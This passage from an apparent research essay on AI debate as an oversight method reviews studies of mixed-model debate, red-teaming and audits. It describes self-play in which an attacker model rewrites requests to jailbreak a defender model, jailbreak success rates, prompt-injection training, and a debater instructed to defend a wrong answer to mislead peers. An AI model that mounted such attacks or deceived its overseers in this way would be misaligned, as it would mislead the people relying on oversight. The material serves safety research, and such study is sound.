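The rules of Go determine the winner without error, so if the adversary captures a circular group, the capture counts whatever KataGo had predicted. In debate, a critic trained against a frozen proposer would need to persuade a person or a language model, and could win by exploiting the judge's errors. A high win rate would therefore be weaker evidence of a blind spot in debate than in Go, unless researchers also checked the answers.

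Debaters can also point out errors in words. The Go adversary had to build its trap over many moves, and KataGo sometimes escaped with ordinary moves that it might have played anyway. In a debate, the flaw is already in the proposer's answer, so a critic that notices it can name it immediately. But a critic can also describe a flaw that doesn't exist, whereas a Go program can't claim a capture that hasn't happened.

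Another difference is that language models start from human text, whereas KataGo learned without human games. Even someone who has played Go for only a few months might see that a circular group is in danger. A language model's training text includes people's explanations of many mistakes, so the model may be able to recognise errors that would rarely come up in self-play. But human text also contains widespread misconceptions, such as the belief that a seahorse emoji exists, and both copies may learn those too.

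### One language model as attacker and defender

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used self-play to make language models safer. One set of weights played both an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrote a request to make the defender either give a harmful answer or refuse a harmless request. A separate model judged the outcome, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Each role could reason in private. The researchers trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

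An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender kept succeeding but became repetitive, with a single tactic accounting for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. The wording of the self-play attacks was also much less predictable to the original model.

Training only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks, had a similar limitation. It soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks, but was less successful against others. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B on four sets of test prompts:

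| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74% | 51% | 37% |
| WildGuardTest | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| HarmBench | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| DAN | 22% | 10% | 11% |

For both trained models in the table, training also included ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities. Self-play had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak and a smaller one on WildGuardTest and HarmBench, but none on DAN. The models don't seem to have merely learned to fool the judge used in training, since they also improved on tests with other judges or predefined labels.

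Self-play still left many weaknesses. A system that plans attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B 76% of the time and against the self-play version 66%. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium would give an answer the judge rates as safe to every possible prompt. The remaining successful attacks suggest that training was far from that point, though some may reflect differences between the judges.

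These results are compatible with those from Go, where an adversary exposed the weakness by training against a frozen opponent. The attacker here also found a weakness when its defender was frozen, but it did not need to find another because the first one kept working. In self-play, the defender learned to resist familiar attacks, so the attacker had to find new ones. A fixed target may therefore be better for finding out whether a serious weakness exists, and a changing one for finding many different weaknesses. *GPT-Red* (2026) supports the second point. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker slips malicious instructions into the text a model reads. Defenders became more resistant when they trained against attackers that were also learning than when they trained against frozen ones.

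An attacker has an easier task than a critic that shares the false belief it is meant to expose. The attacker can try many wordings and learn from the judge which ones work, without knowing why the defender fails. A critic can search in the same way only if the judge can recognise a successful objection.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes training closer to a debate about reasoning errors. A model inserts a mistake into one of its own correct solutions, then learns to recover from it and reach the known answer. As the model gets better at recovering, it has to invent mistakes that are harder to fix. This could make a critic better at noticing bad steps, but the training uses only problems that the model already solves reliably, so it leaves out the problems that both copies would get wrong.

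## Proposed remedies and the evidence for each

### Debaters from different model families

The most direct remedy is to use different models for the two sides. A critic from another developer has its own weights and partly different training data, so it may reject a false claim that a copy of the proposer would accept. This could expose even a blind spot, unless the critic shares it. Many errors would still go undetected, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

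Most experiments with mixed groups use discussion followed by a vote, not debate before a judge. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested four discussion methods with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. In mixed groups, one of the two models, chosen at random, wrote each response. With the simplest method, mixed groups averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% for groups using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for groups using only Llama. Mixed groups beat the better same-model group in three of the four methods. The gains came mainly from questions that only one of the two models could solve. Mixed groups did badly on questions that both same-model groups got wrong.

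A mixed group might do just as well by voting instead of discussing. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested this with 80 teams of three small open-weight models. Each team either discussed a question for three rounds or voted over nine separate answers from the same three models, so both conditions produced nine answers. Discussion scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same difference. In discussion, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams, but they still scored slightly higher by voting. Voting also took less computation, because models in a discussion have to reread one another's answers.

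Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) found a similar pattern in *PACE*, a reanalysis of nine published studies of groups of models. Eight of the studies compared the group with repeated sampling or with a single model given similar resources, and in all eight the group did worse on average. Six of the nine were sceptical audits, so they don't represent the field.

How much mixing models helps depends heavily on which models are combined. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of ten, with five copies of each of two models, did worse than the better same-model team in six of eight comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, Qwen and Llama together scored 33.7% after discussion, although Qwen alone scored 58.8%. On the same problems, Llama and Ministral together scored 62.0%, while Llama alone scored 39.3% and Ministral alone scored 20.7%. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), most mixed groups scored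 between the worst and the best same-model groups.

These results may understate how well a mixed pair could do in front of a good judge. A debate needs only one debater that knows the truth and can show it, whereas a vote fails unless most of its members are right. Mixing also helps because Carro and colleagues found that models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs, and a critic from another family may believe the correct answer it is defending.

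Pairing different models gives up the even match that Irving and colleagues wanted from self-play. Suppose the proposer is 200 Elo points better at debating than the critic, so it wins about 76% of debates when neither side has the better case. If being right adds 100 points to the critic's rating, the proposer still wins about 64% of the debates in which it defends a falsehood, and training reinforces those false answers. Skill matters among people too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence.

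An outside model also has to be trustworthy. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) had groups of three models discuss hard mathematics problems:

| Group | Changed answers that ended up wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 42% |
| Two copies and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 71% |
| Two copies and a gpt-oss-120b told to defend a wrong answer | 90% | 22% |

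The middle column covers changes after the first exchange. By that measure, a newcomer is worth adding unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98%, because a hostile one barely raises a rate that was already high. By final accuracy, the threshold is about 59%, because an honest newcomer raises accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20. The accuracy with an honest newcomer also seems to include the newcomer's own answers, so part of the gain may simply come from adding a participant that is better at math.

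Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to add variety, but it seems to reduce accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, and gave each copy its own. Accuracy mostly fell, and it fell furthest when the personas were nearly identical, so role-playing itself seems to have caused the drop. Varying how randomly the copies chose their words made no difference. The models were small, and the drop was smaller for the more capable ones.

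### Separate weights, past opponents and exploiters

A developer with only one strong model can still give the proposer and the critic separate weights by starting with two copies of the model and training each only on its own role. The critic can then specialise in finding faults without interference from proposer training. It still starts with the same false beliefs as the proposer, so separate weights mainly help with errors the critic can already partly recognise.

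There is little direct evidence that giving the debaters separate weights helps. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the most accurate mixed group combined two variants of one small Qwen model, with three members trained on their own debates and two trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. This group scored 56.9% after discussion, compared with 52.4% for a group without debate training. But the group without debate training also included a different, older Qwen model, so the difference can't be attributed to separate weights.

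League training goes further. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, which reached the top human league in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. The main players trained against themselves and saved versions of earlier players. Other players, called exploiters, trained only to beat the current main players or the league as a whole, and didn't need to be good all-round players. When an exploiter found a weakness, a saved copy of the exploiter stayed in the league, so the main players had to keep defending against it. Exploiters also restarted periodically from a model trained on human games, which kept them from settling into the main players' habits.

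Including saved earlier versions of the proposer in debates would give the critic more practice at finding errors. Suppose the current proposer is wrong once in 1,000 answers and an early version was wrong 30% of the time. If a fifth of all debates use the early version, the critic encounters about 61 wrong answers per 1,000 debates instead of one. This should prevent the forgetting that Irving and colleagues feared, but early versions mostly make mistakes that training has since corrected. To find a mistake that has survived training, developers would need an exploiter, a critic that trains against a frozen proposer.

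Exploiters found a serious weakness in KataGo, but repeated rounds of attack and defence didn't remove it. Using exploiters in debate would also take a lot of human work, because people would have to check that an exploiter's winning objections are true and don't just take advantage of the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained each side only against its current opponent, so their experiment doesn't show what a league would add.

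### Search, code and experiments

One remedy is to give the copy acting as critic access to outside information. If it can search the Unicode tables, run a program or carry out an experiment, it may find a fact that the model's weights lack. Few other remedies could directly address a blind spot that both copies share.

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, rebuttal added little, but evidence from both sides helped. Their judge was right 68% of the time when it assessed a single advocate, and 72% of the time when the researchers combined its separate assessments of an advocate for each side.

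Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if debaters' private evidence carries no information about the answer beyond what they all see, exchanging messages cannot add any. But private evidence may be useful only in combination. Suppose three debaters each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the three numbers add up to an odd total. A debater who knows only two of the numbers has a 50–50 chance of guessing correctly and needs the third to be sure.

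Debate also depends on the debaters mentioning what they know. In an experiment from the same paper, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to choose one of four candidates. They all saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one. A single copy with all the evidence chose correctly 92.5% of the time. After discussion, the five copies chose correctly only 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every copy mentioned all its private criteria in just 6% of cases. A critic in a zero-sum debate has more reason to reveal facts that damage the proposer's case, but it also has a reason to hide facts that help the proposer.

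Outside checks can also filter the changes that debaters make to their answers. Suppose that in each round a wrong answer becomes right with probability 0.2 and a right answer becomes wrong with probability 0.1. Accuracy then drifts towards

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 67%,

so a model that starts at 80% gets worse. Now suppose that a program tests each change and lets through 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probabilities become 0.19 and 0.01, and accuracy drifts towards 95%. This model, also from *PACE*, treats all questions alike. On a blind spot, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right is close to zero, so there is no good change for a filter to let through. The check has to supply a new fact, such as an input on which a program fails.

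Results with code execution are mixed. AgentVerse, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, runs the programs it writes. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.6% of the problems on one programming benchmark, compared with 78.1% for a single model reasoning step by step. On another benchmark, it solved 58.9%, compared with 62.3% for the single model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a small test of 80 Python problems with split evidence and outside verification, and found that discussion scored 8.7 points higher than a control with irrelevant messages. The 95% interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8 points, so the benefit is uncertain. A fair test of debate would give the same tools to a single model, because otherwise the tools may account for the whole gain.

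Tools help only if a debater uses them to check the part that is wrong. In the debate about the 300 candies, a program would have confirmed the addition, but neither copy would have noticed that they had misread the problem. Searching has a similar weakness, since the web pages from which both copies learned a misconception may also be the first results.

### Training critics on planted errors

Researchers can train a critic on planted errors, whose locations they already know. In an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024), people inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The critic learned from ratings of its critiques, which depended partly on whether it caught the planted bug. It also helped people find bugs that nobody had planted. Elasky and colleagues note that critics of this kind sometimes report problems that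 don't exist.

Planted errors probably resemble sampling slips and recognisable errors more than blind spots. Someone who plants a bug starts from working code and changes one part, so the bug tends to clash with its surroundings. A model that has learned something false may instead write a solution in which every step is consistent with that error. When a model plants the errors itself, as in the guided self-play described earlier, it already has the correct answer, so those errors aren't blind spots.

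Tsui's results are another reason for caution, because models caught far fewer of their own uncorrected errors than of inserted ones. Part of this difference is a selection effect, since the models had already failed once to correct their own errors.

Natural errors would make better training material. Developers could collect questions with known answers that a model gets wrong on every attempt, then reward the critic for finding the flaw. Kenton and colleagues came close to this when they trained a critic with an answer key, but they didn't report separately on mistakes the model makes every time. Such training still can't include mistakes that the people writing the answer key also make.

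Training with many planted errors may also make a critic too suspicious. Suppose a critic flags 90% of flawed solutions and 5% of sound ones. If half the solutions in training are flawed, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 2% are flawed in actual use, the figure is

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

A judge who learned to trust the critic during training would then reject many sound solutions.

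### Less adversarial formats

Critics that attack every solution have led some researchers to ask whether debaters should compete at all. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested a collaborative format in which two models look for mistakes in another model's response. Each debater defends a verdict but is also told to add evidence the other has missed, accept valid points and name a weakness in its own case. Software checks every quotation against the original text, and a judge makes the final decision.

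The researchers measured performance with an F2 score, which rewards both finding mistakes and avoiding false alarms but gives more weight to finding mistakes. These are averages over three tasks, using responses from GPT-4:

| Debaters | Best single model | Competitive debate | Collaborative debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 79.4 |
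| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 61.2 | 80.9 |

Collaboration did much better than competition in every pairing, but it didn't always beat the best single model. GPT-4o-mini paired with the much weaker Mistral Small scored lower than GPT-4o-mini alone, while Llama-3.1-70B paired with Mistral Small scored 79.8, compared with 77.3 for Llama alone. Two copies of the same model did slightly worse than one alone, though that comparison comes from a separate experiment that wasn't repeated ten times as the others were. The procedure also skips the debate whenever the two initial verdicts agree, so an error that leads both copies to the same verdict is never debated.

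Chen and colleagues prove that collaborative debate is never worse than competitive debate, but the result depends heavily on the proof's assumptions. The proof rewards collaborating debaters for information about the true answer, and nobody can calculate that reward without knowing the answer. It also compares the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, in which the judge learns nothing from the arguments.

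*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes disagreement resolution, a method that lets the debaters change sides. The study paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions. In each of up to five turns, the two models identify the point their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A much weaker model reads the exchange and gives the verdict. It was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate and 57.0% after independent arguments from the two models.

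That is a clear gain over debate, but trusting the better model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The weak judge also had little influence, since the models reached agreement on at least 96% of questions and one of the judges accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The published figures imply that about 40% of disputes between GPT-4o and Claude ended with both models agreeing on the wrong answer, even though one had started with the right one. When a stronger model judged that pair, standard debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

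The experiment can't show what happens to shared errors, because Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that exactly one model got right at the start. With copies of one model, the format would mostly settle disagreements caused by random sampling, and it might settle them on the wrong answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B discuss general-knowledge and reasoning questions. After three rounds, all five agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately. A judge who trusted unanimous answers would therefore accept a wrong one far more often after the discussion.

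In Young's game, rivalry keeps debaters from pooling their knowledge. This supports cooperation only when the debaters know different things. Attempts to make AI peer reviewers more independent, including by discouraging conformity, improved their scores but did not restore independent judgement. A simple precaution is to show the judge the debaters' first answers. This preserves any disagreement from before the discussion, but it can't create disagreement between copies that agreed from the start.

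### Rewarding admissions of ignorance

If the proposer can earn something by saying it doesn't know, it has less reason to invent an answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which gave the example of the three birthdays, suggests a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the test requires. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects

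p − 3(1 − p)

points, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model guessing at a birthday should therefore decline to answer. A model that is 95% sure there is a seahorse emoji expects 0.80 points and answers anyway. The rule works for gaps that a model can sense, but not for false beliefs that it holds firmly.

In a debate, the judge's verdict has to replace the answer key. Suppose the proposer earns a fixed reward of 0.6 for admitting ignorance. It should then do so whenever it expects to win less than 60% of the judge's votes. If the copies share a false belief and the judge doesn't know better, the proposer expects to win more than that, so it keeps answering. A higher reward would produce more admissions but also teach the proposer to avoid hard questions it could solve. To discourage this, training could reward the critic for showing that the question has a findable answer, as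 Irving and colleagues' idea of defending an admission implies.

The confidence that models report is not yet a reliable guide to whether their answers are right. Jiang and colleagues asked their models to report low, medium or high confidence, counted "high" as a 75% chance of being right, and scored each report by its squared error. For wrong answers, a model would score 0.56 if it always reported high confidence and 0.25 if it always reported medium. The four models scored between 0.41 and 0.55 when they kept or adopted a wrong answer, so they must often have reported high confidence.

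### Auditing a random sample

An audit doesn't correct shared errors, but it can show how many might remain. The developer picks answers at random from those that passed the debate, and people establish the truth of each one without relying on the model or its judge. If 1% of all such answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

If auditors find no errors in 300 answers, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in n answers, the upper limit is about 3/n. One error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, auditors would need to find no errors in about 3,000 answers. If each check takes an expert two hours, that is 6,000 hours instead of 600.

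The limit covers every wrong answer that got through, including chance errors in sampling. To find which errors are shared, the developer can ask the model each of the questions that produced them several more times, then tell a fresh copy to attack any answer that recurs. Errors that the copy misses are probably blind spots.

A low overall error rate doesn't rule out individual blind spots. If one false belief affects one answer in 1,000, an audit of 300 answers has only about a 26% chance of including an example. A 1% error rate means 10,000 wrong answers in a million, which may be tolerable for trivia but not for safety research. Developers could learn more by auditing additional answers on important topics, as long as they report those results separately from the random sample.

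Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of wrong answers, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on the error rate. If they hold the same false belief as the model, a larger sample doesn't help reveal the error. The result also applies only to the kind of question in the sample, so an audit of mathematics answers provides little evidence about research plans, whose quality people may be unable to judge for years.

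| Remedy | Errors it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different model families | Shared errors and blind spots that the other model lacks | Moderate for discussion, where voting often does as well; weak for trained debate |
| Separate weights | Errors the critic partly recognises | Weak |
| Past opponents and exploiters | Forgotten skills and weaknesses that a search can reach | Good in games; indirect for debate |
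| Search, code and experiments | Blind spots about facts that a debater can check | Strong in principle; mixed in small experiments |
| Planted errors | Sampling slips and recognisable errors | Moderate; weak for blind spots |
| Less adversarial formats | Disagreements, including those caused by sampling slips | Moderate for different models; unfavourable for copies |
| Rewarded admissions of ignorance | Gaps in knowledge that the model can sense | Weak |
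| Random audits | None directly, but they limit the total error rate | Strong where auditors can establish the truth |
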